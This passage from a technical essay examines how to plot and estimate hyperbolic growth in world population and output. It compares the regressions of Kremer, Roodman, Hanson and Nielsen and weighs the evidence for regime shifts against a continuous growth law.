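Another option is to plot doubling time against the date, instead of growth rate against output. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, plotted how long the world economy took to double from various dates, with the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The doubling times fall along a nearly straight line until about 1960, and the Industrial Revolution does not stand out. Alexander calls the choice of 2020 arbitrary and says the pattern is similar with the logarithm of output on the horizontal axis.

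The choice of reference year strongly affects the right-hand side of the chart. If the axis runs from 10,000 BC to 2010, the half-century after 1960 takes up a quarter of its width when the reference year is 2020, but only 9 percent when it is 2100. The recent flattening therefore looks much longer with 2020. Alexander was wary of relying on graphs with "a lot of weird transformations" and on "writing off a lot of outliers."

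This display also makes the scale exponent, B, hard to see. Under the hyperbolic law, the growth rate at date t is 1/(B·(t_c − t)), where t_c is the date of the singularity, so the doubling time is about 0.69·B·(t_c − t). On logarithmic axes, with t_c as the reference year, the line has a slope of 1 for every positive B, and B affects only its height. Periods of decline do not appear, since a shrinking economy has no doubling time.

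Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues avoid needing a reference year by plotting the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, against the calendar date. For any positive B, this gives a straight line with slope −B that reaches zero at t_c. But on a linear scale, the point for 10,000 to 5000 BC is at a height of about 22,400 years and the point for the 1960s is at 50, so the plot is useful mainly within the last few centuries.

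Plots of the level against time look smoother than any of these. Roodman plots GWP against the number of years until 2050, with both axes logarithmic, and the farming and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle undulations." This is partly because a change in the growth rate takes a long time to affect the level much. If population had grown from 1600 to 1650 as fast as it did in the next half-century, it would have been about 12 percent higher in 1650. On a logarithmic chart from 4 million to 5.3 billion people, that difference is less than 2 percent of the height. On the growth-rate plot, the point for 1600 to 1650 drops to zero.

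### Reciprocals of the level

The last display plots one divided by population against the date, so it does not require growth rates. Nielsen (2015) uses it in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*. If B is 1, the plotted value falls by s each year, so the points lie on a straight line sloping downward. With population in billions, Nielsen's line for 1400 to 1950 gives an s of 0.00448, so the growth rate rises by 0.45 percentage points for each additional billion people. This is close to the 0.49 that the corrected calculation gives for 1800 to 1990.

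Directions are reversed on this plot. The line bends upward when growth falls below the earlier hyperbolic path and downward when growth rises above it. The line is flat when growth is zero and rises when the population falls, so declines cause no technical difficulty.

However, this chart has the opposite scale problem to Kremer's. With population in billions, the reciprocal is 250 for 4 million people, 5.9 for the 170 million of AD 1, and 0.19 for the 5.33 billion of 1990, so the last two thousand years fit into the bottom 2.4 percent of the chart. Nielsen remarks that the earlier era dwarfs the later one, and draws the later one separately.

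Taking reciprocals greatly magnifies errors in small populations. The atlas and HYDE differ by only 0.4 million people in 10,000 BC, but the reciprocals differ by 23, nearly four times the whole range since AD 1. Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, acknowledges that the display magnifies discrepancies at small values. For large populations, the reciprocals are close together. Those of 5 billion and 10 billion differ by only 0.1, so even a dramatic modern slowdown is invisible without a separate panel.

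The straight line also depends on B being exactly 1, as Nielsen says. If B is 0.5, 1/√y falls in a straight line, while 1/y follows a curve that is steep at first and gentler later. Nielsen fits one line to 10,000–500 BC and another, 6.5 times less steep, to the period after AD 500, and treats the centuries between them as a transition from one hyperbolic path to another. A single law with B below 1 would also produce a steep early section and a gentler later one, so the change in steepness is weak evidence for a transition. The transition may still be real, because Nielsen also finds that the growth rate itself fell between 500 BC and AD 500, which a single law would not produce. An analyst can check by plotting y^(−B) against the date for several values of B, or by returning to the plot of growth rate against level on logarithmic axes, where B is the slope and doesn't have to be chosen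 in advance.

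## Estimating how strongly growth rises with level

The simplest way to measure the slope of the plot is to fit a straight line to it. Kremer did this by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points:

growth rate = a + b × population

The intercept, a, is the line's growth rate at a population of zero. The slope, b, is how much the growth rate rises with each additional billion people. In his theory the growth rate is proportional to population, so the slope should be positive and the intercept zero. Under the null hypothesis the slope should be zero, and the intercept should be positive and close to the average growth rate, which is 0.43 percent a year across his 37 intervals.

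He ran the regression five ways. Growth rates are in percent a year. The figures in parentheses are standard errors, which measure how far an estimate would typically be from the true value by chance if the regression's assumptions hold.

| Sample | Slope | Intercept | R² | Durbin-Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 intervals, equal weights | 0.524 (0.026) | −0.002 (0.036) | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 27 intervals from 200 BC, equal weights | 0.537 (0.033) | −0.032 (0.054) | 0.91 | 1.14 |
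| All 37 intervals, weighted by length | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.0004 (0.0012) | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 27 intervals from 200 BC, weighted by length | 0.548 (0.038) | −0.057 (0.025) | 0.79 | 1.52 |
| 11 evenly spaced intervals | 1.11 (0.155) | −0.190 (0.060) | 0.85 | 2.42 |

In the first row the slope is twenty standard errors above zero, and the intercept is indistinguishable from zero. R² is the share of the variation in growth rates that the line accounts for, and 0.92 is very high. (The slope in the last row is higher because growth has more time to rise during a long interval, as explained earlier.)

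The last two rows fit the theory less well, because their intercepts are significantly below zero. Taken literally, they imply that a world population below about 100 million (fourth row) or 170 million (fifth row) would shrink, which is not what happened. A fitted line has a negative intercept like this if the true relationship gets steeper as population rises, or if growth jumps late in the record. So these rows support the idea that the growth rate rises with population, but not that it rises in strict proportion.

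In least squares, a point's influence on the slope depends on how far its population is from the average. By that measure, the eight intervals that start in 1900 or later have about three-quarters of the influence in the first row. The result therefore mostly describes the twentieth century and doesn't settle whether the slope also appears in pre-industrial data.

Two series that both trend upward can produce a high R² even if neither affects the other. If the match were accidental, the residuals (the gaps between the points and the line) would tend to wander off instead of returning to zero. Kremer tested for such wandering and could reject it at the 1 percent level, though only just. He also tried the calendar year in place of population, and it explained almost nothing, because growth did not rise steadily with time. An exponential function of the date, with the right time constant, can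 displace population as the explanatory variable, but he argued that few plausible economic causes grew exponentially over this period.

### Other series and regions

The three alternative population series give similar slopes, with standard errors of 0.030 for Deevey's, 0.058 for Clark's and 0.062 for Durand's. The fit to Durand's series deserves little confidence because it uses only five points, and a line through so few points nearly always appears to fit well.

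Kremer also ran the regression separately for three regions, using 22 intervals between 200 BC and 1975.

| Region | Slope | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.55 (0.32) | 0.080 (0.065) | 0.55 |
| China | 1.21 (0.41) | 0.021 (0.108) | 0.30 |
| India | 4.08 (0.48) | −0.275 (0.086) | 0.78 |

All three slopes are positive and significant. They are larger than the world slope partly because each region holds only a fraction of the world's people. If growth everywhere depended on world population and a region always held a fifth of it, the slope against the region's own population would be five times the world slope, or about 2.6.

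The regional regressions give some reassurance that no single region produces the world result, but they are not three new tests of the theory. Europe, China and India exchanged technology, and the theory concerns the whole population that shares ideas. The regional figures also come from the same atlas as the world total. The lower R² values are unsurprising, since a plague or invasion in one region is a bigger shock to that region than to the world.

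### Weighting by interval length

Kremer's intervals range from 10 years to 700,000 years. Random fluctuations partly cancel over a long interval, so its average growth rate is a more reliable guide to the underlying trend. If fluctuations in different years are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the length of the interval. A century's average then has a tenth of the variance of a decade's, and about a third of the typical error.

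Kremer regressed the squared residuals on one divided by the interval length and found that they were roughly proportional. The date of the interval made no difference once he allowed for its length, even though the early population estimates are poor. This is because even a huge error in a population has little effect on the average growth rate over a very long interval. If there were ten times as many people in 300,000 BC as Deevey thought, annual growth from then until 25,000 BC would change by less than 0.001 percentage points. A 10 percent error in the population of 1650 would change annual growth over the previous half-century by about 0.2 percentage points.

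He therefore gave each interval a weight proportional to its length. The slope barely changes, but R² drops from 0.92 to 0.62, because ancient and medieval intervals now count for more and growth in those periods was often far from the line.

Weighting by interval length gives the three intervals before 10,000 BC almost 99 percent of the total weight, because they cover 990,000 of the roughly 1,002,000 years in the table. Population and growth are both close to zero in all three, so they hardly affect the slope but force the line to pass very near the origin. The very precise zero intercept in the third row therefore comes mostly from Deevey's guesses. In the fourth row, which leaves these intervals out, the intercept is no longer zero.

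### Runs of points above and below the line

The Durbin-Watson statistic, which runs from 0 to 4, measures whether neighboring residuals resemble each other. A value near 2 means knowing one residual doesn't help predict the next, while a value well below 2 means a point above the line tends to have neighbors above it too. The statistic is roughly 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between each residual and the one before, so the values of 0.84 to 1.52 in the first four rows imply correlations of about 0.6 down to 0.2.

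All ten intervals that start before 200 BC have growth above the line in the first row, and the next six, from 200 BC to AD 1000, all have growth below it.

This means the 37 points contain less information than 37 independent points would, so the standard errors are probably too small. The slope is twenty standard errors from zero, so it would still differ from zero after correcting them. Long runs of points on one side of the line are also a classic sign that a straight line is the wrong shape for the data.

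Kremer suggested that the relationship might have changed around 200 BC. When he allowed for breaks then and in 1970, the statistic rose to 1.73 for the period in between. A formal test for the earlier break found no evidence of one in the weighted regression, but the unweighted regression pointed to a higher intercept before 200 BC. He thought that people settling new land, or biological evolution, might explain the extra early growth. He also warned that the break might be chance, since a researcher who chooses the date after looking at the data will find breaks too easily. The break may also come from the sources instead of history, because 200 BC is where McEvedy and Jones switched from archaeological evidence to adding up regional estimates.

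### How errors in the estimates affect the slope

Independent errors in the population estimates push the slope downward. For example, suppose the true population was 100 million for 300 years, and a historian estimates it at four dates a century apart, which gives three points on the plot. All the estimates are right except the second, which is 80 million.

| Interval | Estimated starting level (millions) | Calculated growth rate (% a year) |
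|---|---|---|
| First century | 100 | −0.22 |
| Second century | 80 | +0.22 |
| Third century | 100 | 0 |

The lowest level now has the fastest growth, so the fitted line slopes downward, although the true level was constant and true growth was zero. If the mistaken estimate is 120 million instead, the growth rates are +0.18, −0.18 and 0 percent. The highest level has the slowest growth, and the line slopes downward again. Errors in either direction tilt the line downward, so they do not cancel over many intervals.

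Kremer was right that this bias works against his theory, but the effect on his main regression is small. If the population in AD 1 were 75 percent higher or lower than his figure, the slope would still be 0.52. This stability is limited reassurance, because it comes mainly from how little the ancient data influence the slope.

Errors that share a pattern can push the slope up. If a population doubles every century, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800 million, it grows at a constant 0.69 percent a year. But if the two middle estimates are both a quarter too low, the series becomes 100, 150, 300 and 800 million, and the calculated growth rates rise with the level, from 0.41 to 0.69 to 0.98 percent. A historian who believed that population had followed an ever-steeper curve could easily make errors like these.

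### Estimating the exponent

A straight line assumes that the scale exponent, B, is 1. To test that assumption, Kremer replaced population in the regression with population raised to a power, and estimated the power by least squares. He did this with and without length weights, and with and without the two intervals after 1970, which the worldwide fall in birth rates may have affected.

With length weights, B is 1.03 (standard error 0.08) for the full sample and 1.22 (0.11) without the last two intervals. His table gives unweighted estimates of 1.43 (0.12) for the full sample and 0.91 (0.10) for the shorter one, but these two columns appear to be swapped. With an exponent of 1.43, the best fit to the full sample has an R² of about 0.87, while a straight line gets 0.92. Fitting the exponent cannot give a worse result than a straight line, which is the case where the exponent is 1. If the entries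 are swapped, leaving out the two slow recent decades raises B in both the weighted and unweighted versions, as one would expect.

Choices about weights and two decades of data change the four estimates by much more than their standard errors. Kremer advised taking the estimates "with a grain of salt," because quite different exponents fit the data almost equally well. He concluded that B is about one or higher, which in the general version of his model means that total research output rises at least in proportion to population.

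But this method may favor high values of B, because least squares penalizes absolute rather than proportional errors. For 1000 to 500 BC, Kremer's straight line gives growth of 0.024 percent a year, but the figure in his data is 0.139 percent, nearly six times as high. For the 1980s, the line gives 2.33 percent against an actual 1.81, only 29 percent too high. Yet the second error counts about twenty times as much as the first in an unweighted regression.

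On logarithmic axes, the slope of the line is B, and errors are measured proportionally. An ordinary straight-line fit to Kremer's points from 10,000 BC onward, leaving out the four intervals without growth, gives a B of about 0.67. The estimate depends on which intervals are compared. From 1800–1850 to the 1960s, population and its growth rate rose by similar factors, which suggests a B of about 1. From 5000–4000 BC to the 1960s, population rose about 600-fold but its growth rate rose only 60-fold, which suggests a B of 0.64.

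### Letting shocks compound

Kremer's regression models each interval's growth as the value on the curve plus a random error. It doesn't account for Roodman's point that a shock early in an interval affects growth for the rest of it.

Suppose output starts at 100 and grows strictly hyperbolically, with an initial growth rate of 1 percent a year. With no shocks, it reaches 500 after 80 years. If good luck raises output to 110 at the start, it reaches 917 after 80 years, and if a disaster cuts it to 90, it reaches only 321. Shocks of equal size therefore produce a gain of 417 or a loss of 179. Over a long interval, the possible outcomes are skewed, with a long tail on the high side, while ordinary regression assumes that errors follow the same distribution in every interval. Weighting by interval length corrects for differences in the spread of the errors but doesn't remove the skew.

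Roodman therefore wrote a model in which the randomness acts at every moment. Dividing both sides of his equation by output gives the growth rate:

dY/Y = (s·Y^B + δ) dt + σ·Y^(B/2) dW

Here Y is output and dt is a very short time. The term s·Y^B is the familiar law of growth. The constant δ allows for steady growth or decay that does not depend on the level, such as the loss of skills and tools. The last term is random. In it, dW is a tiny nudge, equally likely to be up or down, and σ sets the typical size of the nudges. Each nudge changes Y, which then determines both the next moment's growth and the size of the next nudge.

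The same parameters can produce very different histories. In his post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman showed twenty simulated paths that all start from the estimated output for 10,000 BC. One takes off before 3000 BC, and others still haven't by AD 5000.

In this equation, the quantity Y^(−B) falls in a straight line when there are no shocks. With shocks, it follows a random process that economists already use in finance. The exact probability distribution of that process is known for any length of time, so the method can handle gaps of ten years and 5,000 years in the same way. Roodman estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the recorded series most probable when each data point is taken as the starting point for the next.

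To keep the equation solvable, Roodman made the size of the shocks depend on output in one particular way. With his main estimate of B, the typical shock to the growth rate is about 19 times as large at the output of 2019 as at that of 10,000 BC. He acknowledges that this choice may misrepresent how random economic history was.

### Roodman's estimates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his GWP series (standard errors in parentheses):

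| | Annual data after 1950 | One observation a decade after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC | 0.52 (0.03) | 0.63 (0.04) |
| From 10,000 BC | 0.43 (0.04) | 0.55 (0.05) |

He mildly prefers the estimate of 0.55 in the bottom right. Starting in 10,000 BC avoids combining periods before and after the emergence of language, which probably changed how ideas spread. Using one observation a decade reduces the influence of short-term economic cycles. In an annual series, a boom year tends to precede a weaker one, so high output appears to cause slow growth, which lowers the estimate of B.

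If B is 0.55, doubling output raises the growth rate by a little under half, and multiplying output by ten raises it about 3.6-fold. Roodman calculates that, under some simplifying assumptions, this value of B corresponds to roughly constant returns to investment in technology. He sees no clear long-run trend of ideas becoming harder to find, though they may have become so in recent decades.

The estimate is fairly robust to errors in the early figures. B fell to 0.49 when he scaled down past output by an amount that grows with HYDE's uncertainty, dividing the earliest figure by about 2.7, and rose to 0.62 when he scaled it up in the same way. But the model fits output per person poorly, with a B of 1.70 (0.34), presumably because incomes changed little for millennia and then rose suddenly. His check on the GWP fit also found patterns in the errors that the model does not explain.

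To compare his maximum-likelihood method with Kremer's least squares, Roodman generated artificial histories from his own model, with a true B of 0.552. He sampled each one at 36 dates spaced like the real data and estimated B with both methods. The least-squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were too high by 0.019 on average. The maximum-likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. If history works as his model assumes, least squares would need about seven times as much data to be equally precise. As he points out, maximum likelihood is theoretically guaranteed to do well when the model is correct, and the simulation can't show whether it is.

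For world population, Roodman's method gives a B of 0.56 (0.07), about half of Kremer's 1.03. Imprecision alone is unlikely to explain the gap. In the simulated histories, least squares was almost unbiased, and a gap this large would be more than three of its standard deviations, though the comparison is only approximate because the simulations were of GWP. Two differences probably account for much of the gap. Roodman's data run to 2019 and include more of the recent slowdown in population growth. His model also assumes that shocks are small when population is small, so it gives weight to misses in ancient growth rates that Kremer's regression effectively treats as negligible.

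A single exponent may not describe the whole period. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025) fits exponential growth of about 0.036 percent a year to population from 10,000 to 3000 BC, and faster-than-exponential growth only after that. If this is right, B was zero for those seven thousand years, and an estimate from the whole record averages over periods with different values of B.

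### Whether to test B = 1 or B above 0

Whether an estimate counts for or against hyperbolic growth can depend on how the hypothesis is defined. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel defined it as the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy, or B = 1, which Kremer's main regression assumes. An estimate of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05 would clearly refute that claim, since it is nine standard errors below 1. But it would also refute exponential growth (B = 0), since it is eleven standard errors above 0.

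Roodman replied in the comments that the test should compare B with 0. Any B above 0 implies infinite output in finite time, and a smaller positive B only delays it. He thought Garfinkel had tested Kremer's particular result, and that readers could mistake a rejection of B = 1 for a rejection of accelerating growth in general.

Garfinkel accepted this and explained that he had begun by investigating B = 1 and had only partly revised the document to cover other values. He had kept B = 1 for archaeological series based on radiocarbon dates, because such rough data may be able to distinguish 0 from 1 but not from a small positive number. He also proposed a more definite standard for perfectly accurate data, which he would call consistent with the hypothesis only if a fit to population from 5000 BC to 1700 gave a B not significantly below 0.5.

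This seems like the right resolution for anyone asking whether growth tends to accelerate. B = 1 is still a reasonable value for testing the simplest version of Kremer's theory, though his own variants allow lower values.

The two men still compared hyperbolic growth with different alternatives. As Garfinkel noted, Roodman mostly used constant growth throughout history, while Garfinkel used a single step up in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's test overwhelmingly rejects constant growth, but Garfinkel never defended it. A single step up would also produce a positive B in a fit to the whole record.

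## Checking the result against a history of regime shifts

A continuous growth law would produce an upward slope on the plot, but so would a history of separate growth regimes. Before treating the slope as evidence for either, we need to know what each would look like on the plot.

### The shape of each history

As explained earlier, exponential growth gives a flat line, hyperbolic growth a rising one, and regime shifts a staircase.

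A fourth possibility is that each era's growth fades before the next era begins. The simplest version uses the logistic curve, an S-shaped path toward a ceiling and the textbook biological model of crowding. Suppose that population has settled at 100 million, and a new technology makes room for another 900 million people. The additional population follows a logistic curve, growing at first by 1 percent a year. Total population then grows by 0.09 percent a year when it reaches 110 million and by 0.44 percent at 200 million. Growth peaks at 0.52 percent at 316 million, then falls to 0.44 percent at 500 million and 0.10 percent at 900 million. This forms an arch on the plot, and if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the peak is exactly halfway between the old and new ceilings.

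If each new technology supports faster growth than the last, each arch is higher than the one before, and a line fitted through all of them slopes upward. With only one or two population estimates per era, nobody could see that growth rose and fell within each era. McEvedy and Jones themselves describe population rising after a major invention and then leveling off, which looks more like arches than flat steps.

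In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the economic historian Anton Howes argued that any single improvement adds less and less to growth as it spreads. The first farmers to replace a plough with a tractor may gain a great deal, later adopters gain less, and the effect ends once every farm has one. Howes argued that apparent exponential growth is a series of these curves. Growth looks steady when they come in quick succession, and the economy seems to stagnate when they are far apart. A flat step on the plot could therefore consist of many small arches that the data are too coarse to show.

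### A staircase that looks hyperbolic

Garfinkel pointed out in the same discussion that when a quantity's growth rate has recently risen a lot, a hyperbolic model with B above 0 will often be the simplest one that fits acceptably. He suspects that such a rise is more often a one-time change. For instance, if growth were zero until 1700 and a steady 2 percent a year afterward, a regression on the whole period would still give a positive B.

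This example shows how misleading the fit can be. It uses two of Birchenall's three constant growth rates, 0.05 percent a year for the farming era and 0.7 percent for the period since. The levels are made up, and each is double the one before. The last two columns come from fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes.

| Level (billions) | Growth rate (% a year) | Growth rate on fitted line | Actual rate above or below line |
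|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | + |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | − |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.13 | − |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.26 | + |
| 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.52 | + |
| 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.02 | − |

Growth does not depend on the level within either regime, so the true B is 0 in both. But the fitted B is 0.98, with a standard error of 0.27, which means that the fitted growth rate nearly doubles with each doubling of the level. R² is 0.77. A researcher who trusted these figures would reject exponential growth at the 5 percent level and conclude that the data agree almost perfectly with the simplest version of Kremer's theory.

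B is close to 1 in this example only because of how much data it includes on each side of the jump. If we drop the lowest and highest levels, B rises to 1.52. If we add one more level at each end, 0.05 and 6.4 billion, it falls to 0.73. In a staircase, B depends on the height of the step relative to the range of the data, so widening the range lowers B. Under a hyperbolic law, B should stay about the same however wide the range. Refitting over wider and narrower ranges is therefore a useful check, although with real data the estimate will also vary by chance.

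### What the errors can reveal

Garfinkel had written that Kremer's main regressions show only that the population growth rate has increased, which everyone already knew. Roodman replied in the comments that this overlooks the errors around the fitted line. Anyone can make any curve "fit" by attributing the errors to chance, but the usual regression methods assume that the errors are independent draws from a single distribution, and a wrong model will usually violate that assumption. Roodman's example was an S-curve that predicts almost no growth after 1950, when population in fact kept climbing, so the errors from then on would all be positive. Kremer did test his errors. Garfinkel answered that he had been referring only to the slope estimates.

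Roodman's argument is right in principle, and the staircase example does leave a pattern in the errors. The actual growth rate is flat along each step while the fitted line rises, so the errors fall along each step and then rise sharply at the jump. This gives the signs + − − + + −.

With only six points, however, this pattern is indistinguishable from chance. The signs form four runs (one plus, two minuses, two pluses and one minus), which is the average for three pluses and three minuses in random order. The Durbin-Watson statistic of 2.38 also provides no evidence that neighboring errors resemble each other.

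More points help a lot if the data are clean. With 36 points spaced evenly over the same two steps, about as many as Kremer had, the statistic falls to 0.44 and any test would detect the problem. But historical growth rates are noisy. If random shocks typically scattered these 36 growth rates by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, the statistic would average roughly 1.55, slightly too high for the standard test to reject the straight line at the 5 percent level. So even with a few dozen points, the test may well miss a staircase if growth within each regime was erratic.

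Kremer's Durbin-Watson statistics are mostly well below 2, which suggests that successive errors are positively correlated. A series of regime shifts would explain this, but so would a long run of plagues or a change in the sources, so the correlation doesn't show which model is right.

Roodman checked his own model in a similar way. For each date, he calculated the percentile at which actual GWP fell in the range of outcomes that the model predicted from the previous date. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each should be independent of the last. In his preferred version, they pass a test for even spread, though he warns that the small sample may be the reason. But they are not independent, since they climb steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913 and then fall from 1960 on. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave a probability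 of about 0.1 that GWP in 1820 would be as high as it was.

Roodman concluded that, within his model, noise around a smooth law could not explain the apparent bursts of acceleration, and that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic." This is a notable concession, but a probability of 0.1 is fairly weak evidence, since a true model would do as badly one time in ten. The regime view has the same kind of problem. Hanson says the main errors in his own model seem to come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which the model does not explain. Anyone who rejects the hyperbolic law for leaving patterned errors should apply the same test to the regime view.

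### Hanson's sum of exponentials

A literal staircase has vertical jumps, but few people think that the whole world changed its growth rate overnight. Hanson's formal version of the regime view, which he revised in 2000, allows for gradual transitions. It treats world output as the sum of several sectors, each growing at its own constant rate:

Y(t) = c₁·e^(g₁t) + c₂·e^(g₂t) + c₃·e^(g₃t) + …

Each c is a sector's size at the starting date, and each g is that sector's growth rate. The fastest-growing sector starts out so small that it hardly affects the total. It eventually becomes most of the economy, and from then on the total grows at nearly that sector's rate.

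At any moment, the growth rate of total output is the average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output, so a sudden change in one small part of the world barely affects it at first. Suppose the whole world has been growing by 0.1 percent a year, and then a region with 1 percent of world output abruptly starts growing by 2 percent a year and continues at that rate.

| Years after the switch | World output | Fast region's share | World growth rate (% a year) |
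|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 117 | 6% | 0.22 |
| 200 | 176 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 300 | 537 | 75% | 1.53 |
| 400 | 3,129 | 95% | 1.91 |

The only abrupt event in this history happens at year 0, when world growth rises from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, a change too small to detect in any historical series. The large increase comes smoothly over the next few centuries, and the fast region takes about 230 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of output. Comparing year 100 with year 300 gives a B of about 1.3, although neither region's growth rate depends on the level of anything.

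So a smooth rise in world growth is not good evidence against a sharp regime shift. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favors continuous acceleration, suggested in the comments that apparent discontinuities in the world total probably arise when a smaller group far outpaces everyone else. Garfinkel thinks the local character of the Industrial Revolution supports a regime shift. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people, is usually thought to have made negligible technical progress then. A theory in which more people means more ideas doesn't easily explain why the change began in such a small place, although Kremer's version does not strictly predict where it would begin.

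Hanson fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. With four sectors, the average error is 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The sectors double every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He calls the first two hunters and farmers and the last industry, but he has no natural interpretation for the third. It seems to be there only because the transition to industry was slower than a simple sum would produce, and the fit is visibly much worse without it.

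He therefore prefers a version with three sectors and an adjustable speed of transition. It combines two sectors x and y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. The larger a is, the sharper the switch. Hanson estimates an a of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, and suggests that the two competed for the same land and labor. For the change from farming to industry, he estimates an a of only 0.094, which he interprets as the two helping each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

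With these estimates, industry's weight in the growth rate takes about 430 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, roughly from 1800 to 2230. All our reliable growth data would then come from the transition. Nobody has observed the final growth regime, in which output doubles every 6.3 years. The model is therefore very hard to refute with modern data, because it predicts a long rise in the growth rate over the same period as hyperbolic growth does.

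There are some reasons to discount the better fit. Both of Hanson's versions have eight adjustable parameters, whereas a hyperbolic curve has at most three. Christiano complained that a plain model of three exponentials fits the data since 1500 terribly, and the slow-transition parameter fixes this. Hanson also used De Long's preferred output series, which includes an extra fourfold increase after 1800.

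On the other hand, the four-sector model forecast well. Fitted only to output up to 1900, it predicted a 35-fold increase over the following century, close to the 37-fold increase in the series. Awkwardly for Hanson, the three-sector version, which he prefers and which has the better interpretation, predicted only a 22-fold increase.

Roodman objects on more theoretical grounds that the model, taken literally, implies the seeds of industry already existed two million years ago and only needed time to grow large enough to measure. He notes that a sum of exponentials can come from a system of equations in which each sector's size determines its next increase, but Hanson does not offer one as an economic theory. Besides the minimum scale mentioned earlier, Hanson suggests that a larger economy might have more chances to discover a new way of growing. In either case, the level of output would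 affect when the next regime begins rather than how fast the current one grows.

### Time as a confounder

Population and output mostly rose over time, so anything else that increased over the same period could be the cause of faster growth. On the plot, its effect would look like an effect of the level.

Suppose that the growth rate rises exponentially with the date for some reason unrelated to population, so that g = g₀·e^(t/k), where k sets how quickly it rises. Adding up this growth over time gives ln(y/y₀) = k·(g − g₀), and therefore

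g = g₀ + ln(y/y₀)/k

The growth rate rises by the same amount each time population doubles. If the rate starts at 0.05 percent a year and doubles every 200 years, it reaches 0.29 percent after population has doubled once, 0.53 percent after two doublings and 0.77 percent after three. The plot slopes clearly upward, even though population has no influence on its own growth. The forecast also differs from that of hyperbolic growth, since population never becomes infinite at a finite date.

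Kremer could not rule out this case statistically, because an exponential function of the date can replace population in his regression, although the calendar year itself cannot. His defense that few economic causes grew exponentially is reasonable, but it assumes that economists have a name for the hidden cause and could measure it. The gradual accumulation of writing, trade routes and legal institutions might not meet those conditions, and it could also depend partly on population.

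A better way to separate time from population is to compare places that experienced the same years with different numbers of people. Kremer compares the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, which rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. When contact resumed around 1500, the Old World was the most technologically advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If growth had accelerated simply with the date, there would be no reason to expect larger regions to be further ahead. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24.

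This is probably the best evidence that population itself mattered, but it is only one ranking of a few very different places. Birchenall objects that Eurasia also had better geography for farming. He prefers to compare the Americas with sub-Saharan Africa, since both stretch from north to south and had few animals that could be domesticated. By his account, Africa had more people and faster population growth after farming began, yet by 1500 its technology was no more advanced and it had fewer cities. This comparison is also imperfect because Africa had some contact with Eurasia, but that contact should, if anything, have helped Africa.

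### Features that could tell the histories apart

The most direct test is to fit a slope within each regime. A staircase predicts a B of 0 on every step, while a hyperbolic law predicts the same positive B throughout. A single line fitted to an arch could come out flat because the arch rises and then falls, so the analyst should also look at each half separately. The analyst should choose the regime boundaries from outside evidence, such as the dates when farming spread, because boundaries chosen by looking at the plot will tend to make the steps look flat.

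The farming era seems the best place to try this. Kremer's table has 20 intervals between 5000 BC and 1700, with starting populations from 5 million to 545 million. If growth typically scattered around its trend by a factor of two, these populations would give B a standard error of about 0.11, small enough to distinguish 0 from Roodman's 0.55. But more than two-thirds of that precision comes from the four earliest intervals, whose population figures are little more than guesses.

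Unsurprisingly, then, researchers disagree about the result. Garfinkel fits the power law to population up to 1700 and gets a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth. Kremer gives longer intervals more weight and finds a significant effect of population in every sample that ends after 4000 BC. Garfinkel gets a similar result with those weights, but it mostly disappears when he leaves out the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC. That interval covers the beginning of farming, so estimates that include it may combine a step between regimes with any slope within one. Birchenall cannot reject hyperbolic growth in data that end in 200 BC, but finds no sign of it in data that end in 1500.

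Population declines help separate the effect of population level from that of the date. Under a hyperbolic law, a smaller population should grow more slowly. Losing a third of the population would lower the growth rate by about a fifth if B is 0.55, and by a third if B is 1. In a staircase, the growth rate should stay the same as long as the regime lasts. If there is a ceiling, growth should speed up because the survivors have more room.

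The jumps are also steeper than the usual estimates of B imply. In the six-point staircase, growth rises 14-fold during a single doubling of output, which would require a B of 3.8, far above Roodman's 0.55 or Kremer's value of about 1. Even in the smooth transition between the slow and fast regions, world growth triples between years 100 and 200 while output rises by only half. A hyperbolic law can explain such an increase only as a large run of good luck, an explanation that becomes less believable the more often such increases occur.

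## Reading plateaus and jumps

Kremer's regression line gives an expected growth rate for every population, so the simplest way to find plateaus and jumps is to divide observed growth by expected growth. The table does this for eleven of his intervals. It uses his slope of 0.524 percentage points per billion people and leaves out his small negative intercept, which would make expected growth negative in the first row. The last column uses a curve that passes through the point for 1800 to 1850 and has a scale exponent (B) of 0.56, Roodman's estimate for world population.

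| Interval | Starting population (millions) | Observed growth (% a year) | Kremer's line (% a year) | Observed ÷ line | Observed ÷ curve with B = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.0021 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 5000–4000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 0.0026 | 13 | 1.1 |
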